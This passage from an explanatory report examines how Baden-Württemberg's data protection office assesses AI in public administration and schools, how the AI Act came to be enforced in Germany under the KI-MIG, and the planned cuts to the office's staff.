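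The office has become more permissive since 2024, though it does not say so. The warning about unexplainable processing is missing from both lists, and the office mentions traceability only for systems that go beyond an operating tool, for example by issuing decisions automatically. A language model that summarises a citizen's letter is no easier to explain than it was in 2024, but the office now treats the summary as acceptable. It has also changed its tone on efficiency. In 2024 it held that making work easier or cheaper did not establish necessity, while in 2026 it describes an AI system that merely makes work more efficient as a typical operating tool.

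The two papers can be reconciled. If the official has to read the letter anyway, and the AI reveals nothing new about its writer, one can ask only whether reading the letter is necessary and treat the AI as a better word processor. The office's focus on *additional* intrusion suggests it reasons this way. The argument is reasonable for a closed system, but the office should have made it openly, because authorities that relied on the 2024 warning may have turned down tools they can now use.

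### Training, correction and automatic decisions

The 2026 law also makes other parts of the discussion paper outdated. Under the new section 11a, public bodies may reuse personal data to develop, train and test AI for their own tasks if they cannot effectively achieve the system's purpose in another way. Sensitive data require an additional exception. The office had argued that a blanket permission cannot replace weighing each individual case, and had wanted training with more than mild effects to take place only in a sandbox. It had also suggested that authorities first try anonymised or synthetic data (artificial data generated from real records). Parliament passed section 11a without these changes.

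Under section 9a, nobody can demand the correction or erasure of personal data in an AI system as long as this would take disproportionate effort, have considerable ecological consequences or seriously hamper the system's lawful purpose. Instead, the output is filtered where that is proportionate. LfDI Baden-Württemberg had objected, without success, that a filter is only a temporary measure and that an authority may not use AI from which it cannot in practice erase data. The DSK had similarly written in 2024 that filters help people but do not generally amount to erasure. EU law lets a state restrict these rights only as far as necessary and proportionate, so section 9a may end up in court.

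Parliament did change a rule on anonymisation. The draft would have let authorities anonymise any lawfully stored data "for the purpose of data minimisation". The office pointed out that data minimisation is a duty in all processing, not a purpose in itself, and that under the draft an authority might even have sold the anonymised data to software companies. The final version allows anonymisation only if it is necessary for the authority's tasks.

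The law now also allows authorities to use AI video surveillance in public places to protect life and limb or to monitor the condition of public property, unless there are signs that the interests of the people filmed prevail. In 2024 the office had concluded that the LDSG gave them no suitable basis for such surveillance.

A new section 17a in the state's E-Government Act allows authorities to test fully automatic decisions for one to two years, but only where the law leaves them no discretion. The authority must notify its supervisory authority and the interior ministry a month in advance, but the section does not require it to tell Keber's office. LfDI Baden-Württemberg cites section 17a as proof that the legislature sees a threshold between assisting an official and replacing one.

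The state's new coalition wants to go further. It supports a federal rule that would let public bodies anonymise personal data, or replace names with codes, to train and use AI, according to *Baden-Württemberg* (2026), a May statement by the privacy association Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz. The association's chair, Frank Spaeing, was disappointed with the coalition agreement, which also contains plans for data protection supervision.

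### AI in schools

Schools have a more specific rule in section 115b(9) of the state's school act, which lets them process pupils' data with automated, adaptive software to support each pupil's learning. A maths program may therefore detect that a girl keeps making mistakes with fractions and give her more exercises on them. For other uses in lessons, a school can rely on the general clause together with its statutory duty to educate, again only for mild intrusions. In version 2.0, LfDI Baden-Württemberg also calls for special safeguards, because most of the people concerned are children, and says that schools may not process data about health, religion or similar matters in this way.

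The maths program's supplier may not use the girl's answers to train its AI. In the office's view, training an AI system is neither part of a school's educational mission nor a way of "using" adaptive software. The program also may not give her a mark or anything equivalent, because the school act allows it only to support learning. Even without that rule, Article 22 of the GDPR would prevent AI alone from determining a mark that counted towards her report. Her parents' consent would not change this. A school is an authority with power over its pupils, so consent is unlikely to be voluntary, and the right to education cannot depend on it.

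The ban on AI giving marks leaves a grey area. A program supports a pupil's learning when it shows her teacher that she has mastered 60 per cent of the material. But if the teacher turns that figure into a mark at the end of term, the program has in effect graded her.

The AI Act adds a ban on systems that infer pupils' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions. The office notes that lawmakers doubted the science behind these systems because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. It also expects schools to teach teachers and pupils how to handle AI.

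This account of school law dates from October 2024, and the new section 11a of the LDSG has since made it less clear whether schools may train AI systems with pupils' data. Schools are public bodies, so one could argue that they may now do so for teaching. The better argument is probably that the school act, as the more specific law, does not permit such training because it allows adaptive software for only one purpose. The office's paper of June 2026 does not deal with schools.

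### The administration's own systems

The state was using a lot of AI before it had section 3a. In *KI, Verwaltung, Informationsfreiheit*, a talk in Esslingen on 3 June 2025, Keber (2025) presented an overview of AI in the state administration, dated May 2024, with 54 entries. They included many chatbots, text summaries, automatic redaction, help with legal aid applications and objections to property tax assessments, the selection of tax cases, and behaviour detection. He had separate slides on F13, the administration's text assistant, and on JANO, which he presented under the heading of AI and access to information.

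Under the test his office published a year later, a text assistant such as F13 can count as an operating tool when it summarises a document or improves a draft, but behaviour detection cannot. The state's police act has a specific provision allowing police to analyse video with AI, and the office has treated this as evidence that a general rule would not be enough.

Keber's slides only hint at his views on this. He asked whether the systems meet a need or are overloaded, and put question marks after "AI training for the common good" and after the idea that AI might help make the administration more transparent. The event was about freedom of information, his office's other responsibility, and he evidently saw a possible benefit there, since software that redacts files faster could help authorities release more of them.

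Keber ended with a debate from 2005 on whether society was flying blind into new technology. The media philosopher Norbert Bolz trusted the instruments to land the plane safely. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum imagined a captain announcing that the plane had a splendid tailwind and that every instrument had failed. Keber titled the slide "Flying blind. Trust. With data protection", which suggests that he wants society to go ahead with new technology, with data protection as a safeguard.

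## Who should enforce the AI Act, and with what staff

Every EU country must name at least one market surveillance authority for the AI Act, which checks AI systems much as other inspectors check toys or lifts. It can demand a manufacturer's technical documents, inspect the company's premises, order changes and take a product off the market. If a school buys software that helps to grade essays, this authority checks whether the manufacturer has tested it for errors and whether a teacher can overrule it, while the LfDI checks whether the school may process the pupils' texts at all.

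EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, according to the federal government's bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag. Germany took almost a year longer. The data protection authorities wanted the job, while the federal government and several states, including Baden-Württemberg, preferred the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy and other networks.

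### The rule for police, borders, courts and elections

The AI Act mostly lets each country choose who enforces it. Article 74(8) narrows the choice for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the justice system and elections. This includes biometric systems, such as facial recognition, used for these purposes. For these systems, a country must name either its data protection authorities or another authority designated under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Those articles require an authority that takes no instructions, has its own staff and budget, and has members appointed through a transparent procedure.

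On a plain reading, the second option lets a country choose any body that is independent enough, but the data protection authorities read it more narrowly. In HmbBfDI's *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025), Hamburg's commissioner Thomas Fuchs took the article to have already given them the task. In its October *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) argued that the second option exists for countries where a separate data protection authority already supervises the police. It pointed to recital 159 of the Act, which mentions powers the directive has given the market surveillance authorities. Only data protection authorities have such powers so far.

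The recital suggests whom the drafters had in mind, but recitals only help to interpret a law, and the article itself allows "any other" authority that meets the conditions. The DSK seems to have noticed this difficulty. In the same statement, it called Article 74(8) a possibility that the government was wrong not to use, which is a weaker claim than saying the government had no choice.

### The case for the data protection authorities

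The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) had first asked for much more. *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, its position paper of 3 May 2024, proposed making the federal and state data protection authorities Germany's general market surveillance authorities. The DSK argued that they were independent and had long experience of handling complaints and protecting fundamental rights in digital matters. They would also remain responsible for most AI systems, because most process personal data and the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. If they enforced both laws, a company or citizen would usually deal with only one authority.

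The paper also answered the worry that the sixteen states would each apply the Act differently. The federal commissioner would supervise systems offered throughout Germany and represent the country on the European AI Board. The state authorities would mainly check systems that companies and public bodies develop or use internally. Specialist regulators, such as those for cars and finance, would remain responsible for their fields. Under this plan, the federal commissioner in Bonn would have supervised a chatbot for the national market, and the LfDI would have checked how a Stuttgart insurer used its own software on job applicants.

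By September 2025 the data protection authorities were defending a smaller claim. A draft law from the federal digital ministry assigned supervision of the sensitive uses to a new body at the Bundesnetzagentur. One reason the ministry gave was that data protection authorities "primarily" focus on protecting fundamental rights, which it linked to obstacles to innovation. The state authorities responded on 4 September with a joint press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2025). In it, Berlin's commissioner Meike Kamp said that the draft would massively weaken fundamental rights and that the German legislature was not free to decide the matter because EU law already had. She found it odd to exclude authorities from such a sensitive area precisely because they protect people's rights.

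Kamp's second point was stronger than the first. The Act classifies police facial recognition as high-risk largely because it can harm people's rights, so experience with those rights is a qualification for supervising it. In the press release, the state authorities also dropped the broad demand of 2024, writing that they did not need to be responsible for all of the market surveillance.

The DSK added two practical objections in October. First, the data protection authorities would go on supervising the same police systems under data protection law, so the draft created the double structures it was meant to avoid. Second, the draft let a federal agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, supervise AI in state schools and state police forces. To judge whether a police force may use a facial recognition system, the agency would have to interpret state police law, which the DSK considered a clear breach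 of the constitution's division of powers. The state of Hamburg also made this argument in its comments on the draft, calling it imperative to respect the federal division of powers and to involve the data protection authorities.

### What Keber said himself

The press release of 4 September quotes only Kamp and does not mention Keber. The papers of 2024 and 2025 are joint texts of the DSK, so their wording is not Keber's own. His office probably supported both, since he told heise online in early 2026 that the DSK normally decides by consensus and only in exceptional cases by majority.

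In that interview Keber said that data protection authorities would have to cooperate constructively and efficiently with a growing number of bodies dealing with data, AI and digital law, but he did not say who should enforce the AI Act. His office had helped to found MindBW, a network for regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments. Its members include health researchers, an institute for digital ethics and an applied AI institute in Heilbronn. According to Keber, a company that takes part in a sandbox gets a final report stating what is and is not permissible. He rejected the suggestion that sandboxes are lawless, because each project has a plan, milestones and a fixed end.

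His enthusiasm for sandboxes fits one of the DSK's requests of October 2025. The conference wanted the law to make clear that data protection authorities may set up and run AI sandboxes with a data protection focus. Developers have a strong reason to join one, because under the AI Act they are exempt from fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

### The case for one federal authority

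Keber's own state government worked for the opposite outcome. In a 2024 resolution that Baden-Württemberg had helped to table, the conference of the states' digital ministers (Digitalministerkonferenz) welcomed a central role for the Bundesnetzagentur. A year later, Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg (2025) put a proposal to the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments take part in federal lawmaking. The proposal was to pool enforcement of the Act at EU level, or at least at federal level, including for AI built into products. The ministry argued that every state would otherwise have to build up the same expertise, and that a state office would be in a weak position against a non-compliant manufacturer outside the EU.

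The argument about expertise is good, because testing a high-risk system takes engineers as well as lawyers, and it makes little sense for Saarland and Bremen each to hire a team. But the state government also pointed out that its existing product-safety and medical-device authorities had never had to check compliance with fundamental rights, a point that supports the data protection authorities' own bid for the role.

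The DSK conceded that the Act is essentially product regulation, which gave businesses a reason to want a regulator focused on markets. KI Bundesverband (2026), the association of German AI companies, praised the fixed contact point that start-ups would get at the Bundesnetzagentur. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, speaking in Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, also liked the attempt to give one authority as much responsibility as possible. Besides the federal data protection commissioner and the Bundesnetzagentur, Martini and Botta (2024), in a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, considered the competition authority, the federal cybersecurity office and the creation of a new authority.

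Both sides promised companies a single contact, but the DSK meant one authority for both the GDPR and the AI Act, while the business side meant one authority for the whole country. A company cannot have both as long as the states supervise companies' use of data. Businesses also had some reason to distrust the promise of uniformity, because Hamburg's commissioner and the Stuttgart office had publicly disagreed on the basic question of whether a language model can contain personal data.

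### What the KI-MIG decided

The Bundesnetzagentur won the main role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany. The Bundesrat approved the German implementing law in July 2026 after an attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*). The final text is dated 22 July and took effect a week later (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). Its main part, the KI-MIG, makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible unless the law names another authority. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, and the authorities that already check products such as medical devices also check the AI in them.

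The KI-MIG creates an AI market surveillance chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur for the sensitive uses in Article 74(8). The agency's president chairs it, the two vice-presidents are the other members, and they decide by majority. The chamber may neither seek nor accept instructions, and only its members may direct the staff who work for it. It reports to the Bundestag every year. It may not review whether the police met the legal conditions for using a system in an individual case.

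On paper this meets the demand for independence, but the same three people also run a federal agency that has many other dealings with the government. A court may one day have to decide whether that satisfies the directive. The KI-MIG is less strict about independence outside the chamber. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a federal tax authority of breaking the AI Act, it can enforce the law only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two don't agree by a deadline, the ministry takes over the case.

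The data protection authorities won the constitutional argument. Under section 2(6), the states decide who supervises their own public bodies. This leaves the chamber with much less to supervise, because most German police officers, judges and teachers work for a state.

Suppose a company in Karlsruhe develops a program that searches video footage for faces. If the Federal Police want to use it at Stuttgart airport, the chamber supervises the system under the AI Act. If the state police use it in the city centre, an authority named under state law does. If a shopping centre wants to use it to recognise banned visitors, the ordinary Bundesnetzagentur is responsible. In addition, the federal commissioner supervises data protection at the Federal Police, and the LfDI supervises it at the state police and the shopping centre.

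Baden-Württemberg does not appear to have named its authority yet. Article 74(8) also applies to that choice, at least for the police and the courts, so the state needs a body as independent as the directive requires. The LfDI is an obvious candidate, since it already has that independence and supervises how the state police handle data. The state's governing parties have given no sign of wanting this. In the passage of their coalition agreement that Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz (2026) quoted, they endorse pooling AI market surveillance at federal level and do not mention the part that federal law leaves to the state.

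The data protection authorities' other role is to be consulted and to monitor. Market surveillance authorities must involve them when a case touches their field, and the Bundesnetzagentur's central complaints office must forward relevant complaints to them. The competent data protection authority assesses data protection in the agency's sandbox. The DSK also wanted a clause making its members' data protection decisions binding on the Bundesnetzagentur, but the KI-MIG does not contain one. The law also does not expressly allow data protection authorities to run their own AI sandboxes. It leaves that to "competent" authorities, which would probably include the LfDI if it were put in charge of supervising the state's public bodies under the AI Act.

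Nobody may fine a public body under the KI-MIG. A town hall that is unsure whether its software counts as high-risk may ask the Bundesnetzagentur only if a state ministry has first agreed to cover the agency's costs and staff. Otherwise the town hall depends on free advice, such as guidance from Keber's office.

Most of this enforcement structure has little to do yet, because EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to ad-hocnews, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as police work, education and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the meantime, the authorities can act against the practices that the Act has banned since 2025. The federal government must evaluate the new structure for the first time within 18 months of the law taking effect. That means by early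 2028, about two months after the first high-risk duties start.

### Twenty-seven posts

In autumn 2026 the debate shifted from new tasks to staffing for existing ones. Scheibchen (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Baden-Württemberg will massiv beim Datenschutz kürzen*, that the draft state budget would cut the LfDI's posts by 40 per cent over three years. The office would lose 27 of its 67.5 full-time posts, while other parts of the central administration would lose five per cent. According to a petition against the cuts, Baden-Württemberg already has the fewest data protection posts per inhabitant of any German state, about six per million.

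The office received 4,034 complaints in 2024 and 7,673 in 2025. With today's staff, that is a rise from about 60 to about 114 complaints per post. If complaints stayed at the 2025 level, there would be almost 190 per post after the cut. The same people also advise ministries, examine data breaches and write guidance on AI.

Complaint numbers overstate the problem a little, because chatbots make complaining easier and some of the increase may reflect that rather than more violations. Heise online reported that Berlin's authority had described many complaints written with the help of AI chatbots, which raised false expectations about the law. The GDPR still obliges an authority to handle every complaint, whoever drafted it. Complaints rose by 90 per cent in Stuttgart, but they also rose by 62 per cent in Hamburg, where AI applications were among the main subjects, and by about half in Berlin.

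Keber protested in his own name in a statement his office published as *Mehr Aufgaben, größere Arbeitslast, viel weniger Personal* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2026). Scheibchen quotes him as saying that the state was taking a "chainsaw" to the GDPR's right to complain and leaving citizens out in the rain. He argued that his tasks, such as advising companies and authorities on AI, had become more complex, and called six additional posts strictly necessary.

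His legal argument rests on Article 52 of the GDPR, which requires a country to give its supervisory authorities the people, technology and money they need to work effectively. The article sets no minimum, so it doesn't establish that 67.5 posts are lawful and 40.5 are not. But it ties resources to tasks, and for now the authority still has all its tasks. The experts and associations cited in Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Geplante Stellenkürzung* (2026) agree that the cut would breach EU law and also consider it unconstitutional.

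The state's governing parties, the Greens and the CDU, answer that the office will lose these tasks. Their coalition agreement bases the 40 per cent on plans to pool responsibilities in data protection supervision and to pool AI market surveillance at federal level. The CDU also complains that the authority is "bloated", with nearly 70 posts, some of them highly paid, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Datenschutz in BW* (2026).

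The part about AI makes little sense as a reason for savings. The LfDI has never been a market surveillance authority, so it has no posts for that work to give up. The KI-MIG also creates new costs for the states. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), the council that checks the cost of federal bills, put them at about 33.1 million euros a year for the states combined, compared with 15.9 million for the federal government.

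### Moving company supervision to Bonn

The other plan is unfinished. In December 2025 the federal and state governments agreed to reform data protection supervision of the private sector by the end of 2027, and they have since produced two competing models for the reform.

The Bundesrat introduced a bill in August 2026 that would keep company supervision with the state authorities but give the DSK a legal basis and let it make binding majority decisions. A group of connected companies would deal with one lead authority, and other states would have to accept one state's examination. Early that year, Keber, as chair of the DSK, had told heise online that the conference expressly supported a related idea, a permanent secretariat for itself.

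The federal cabinet chose a more radical model on 2 December 2026. It wants to centralise data protection supervision of businesses "as completely as possible" with the federal commissioner, according to *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (Dachwitz, 2026). *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the states would remain responsible for their own authorities and for non-commercial bodies such as clubs. The government thinks it can centralise supervision in this way without the Bundesrat's consent. Its two-page paper is not a bill, and the government has announced the necessary change to the Federal Data Protection Act for 2027.

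The digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the plan in *Bündelung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026) and reported that 93 per cent of companies consider a reform necessary, though that figure does not measure support for this particular plan. In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026), the state authorities call the plan legally untenable and expensive. They prefer the Bundesrat's model and a set of proposals called the Stuttgarter Impulse.

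Nobody has settled how many people the federal commissioner would need. The state authorities once estimated that the federal office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900, while Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, then federal commissioner, spoke of a high two-digit to low three-digit number of extra posts. The cabinet paper gives no figure and makes the plan subject to funding. Dachwitz notes that rising complaints already leave the authorities little time for inspections on their own initiative. Such inspections matter especially for AI, because people rarely complain about a training dataset when they do not know it contains their data.

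If the federal plan becomes law, a smaller LfDI will be easier to justify because the office would lose most of its responsibility for companies. But the state can start cutting the office in 2027, and the office will have to handle complaints about companies until a federal law takes that task away. Under the Bundesrat's model, it would keep the task. The governing parties could have tied each cut to the transfer of a task. Instead, the state parliament's finance committee approved the office's budget on 12 November, and the final vote on the whole budget is planned for 16 December 2026.
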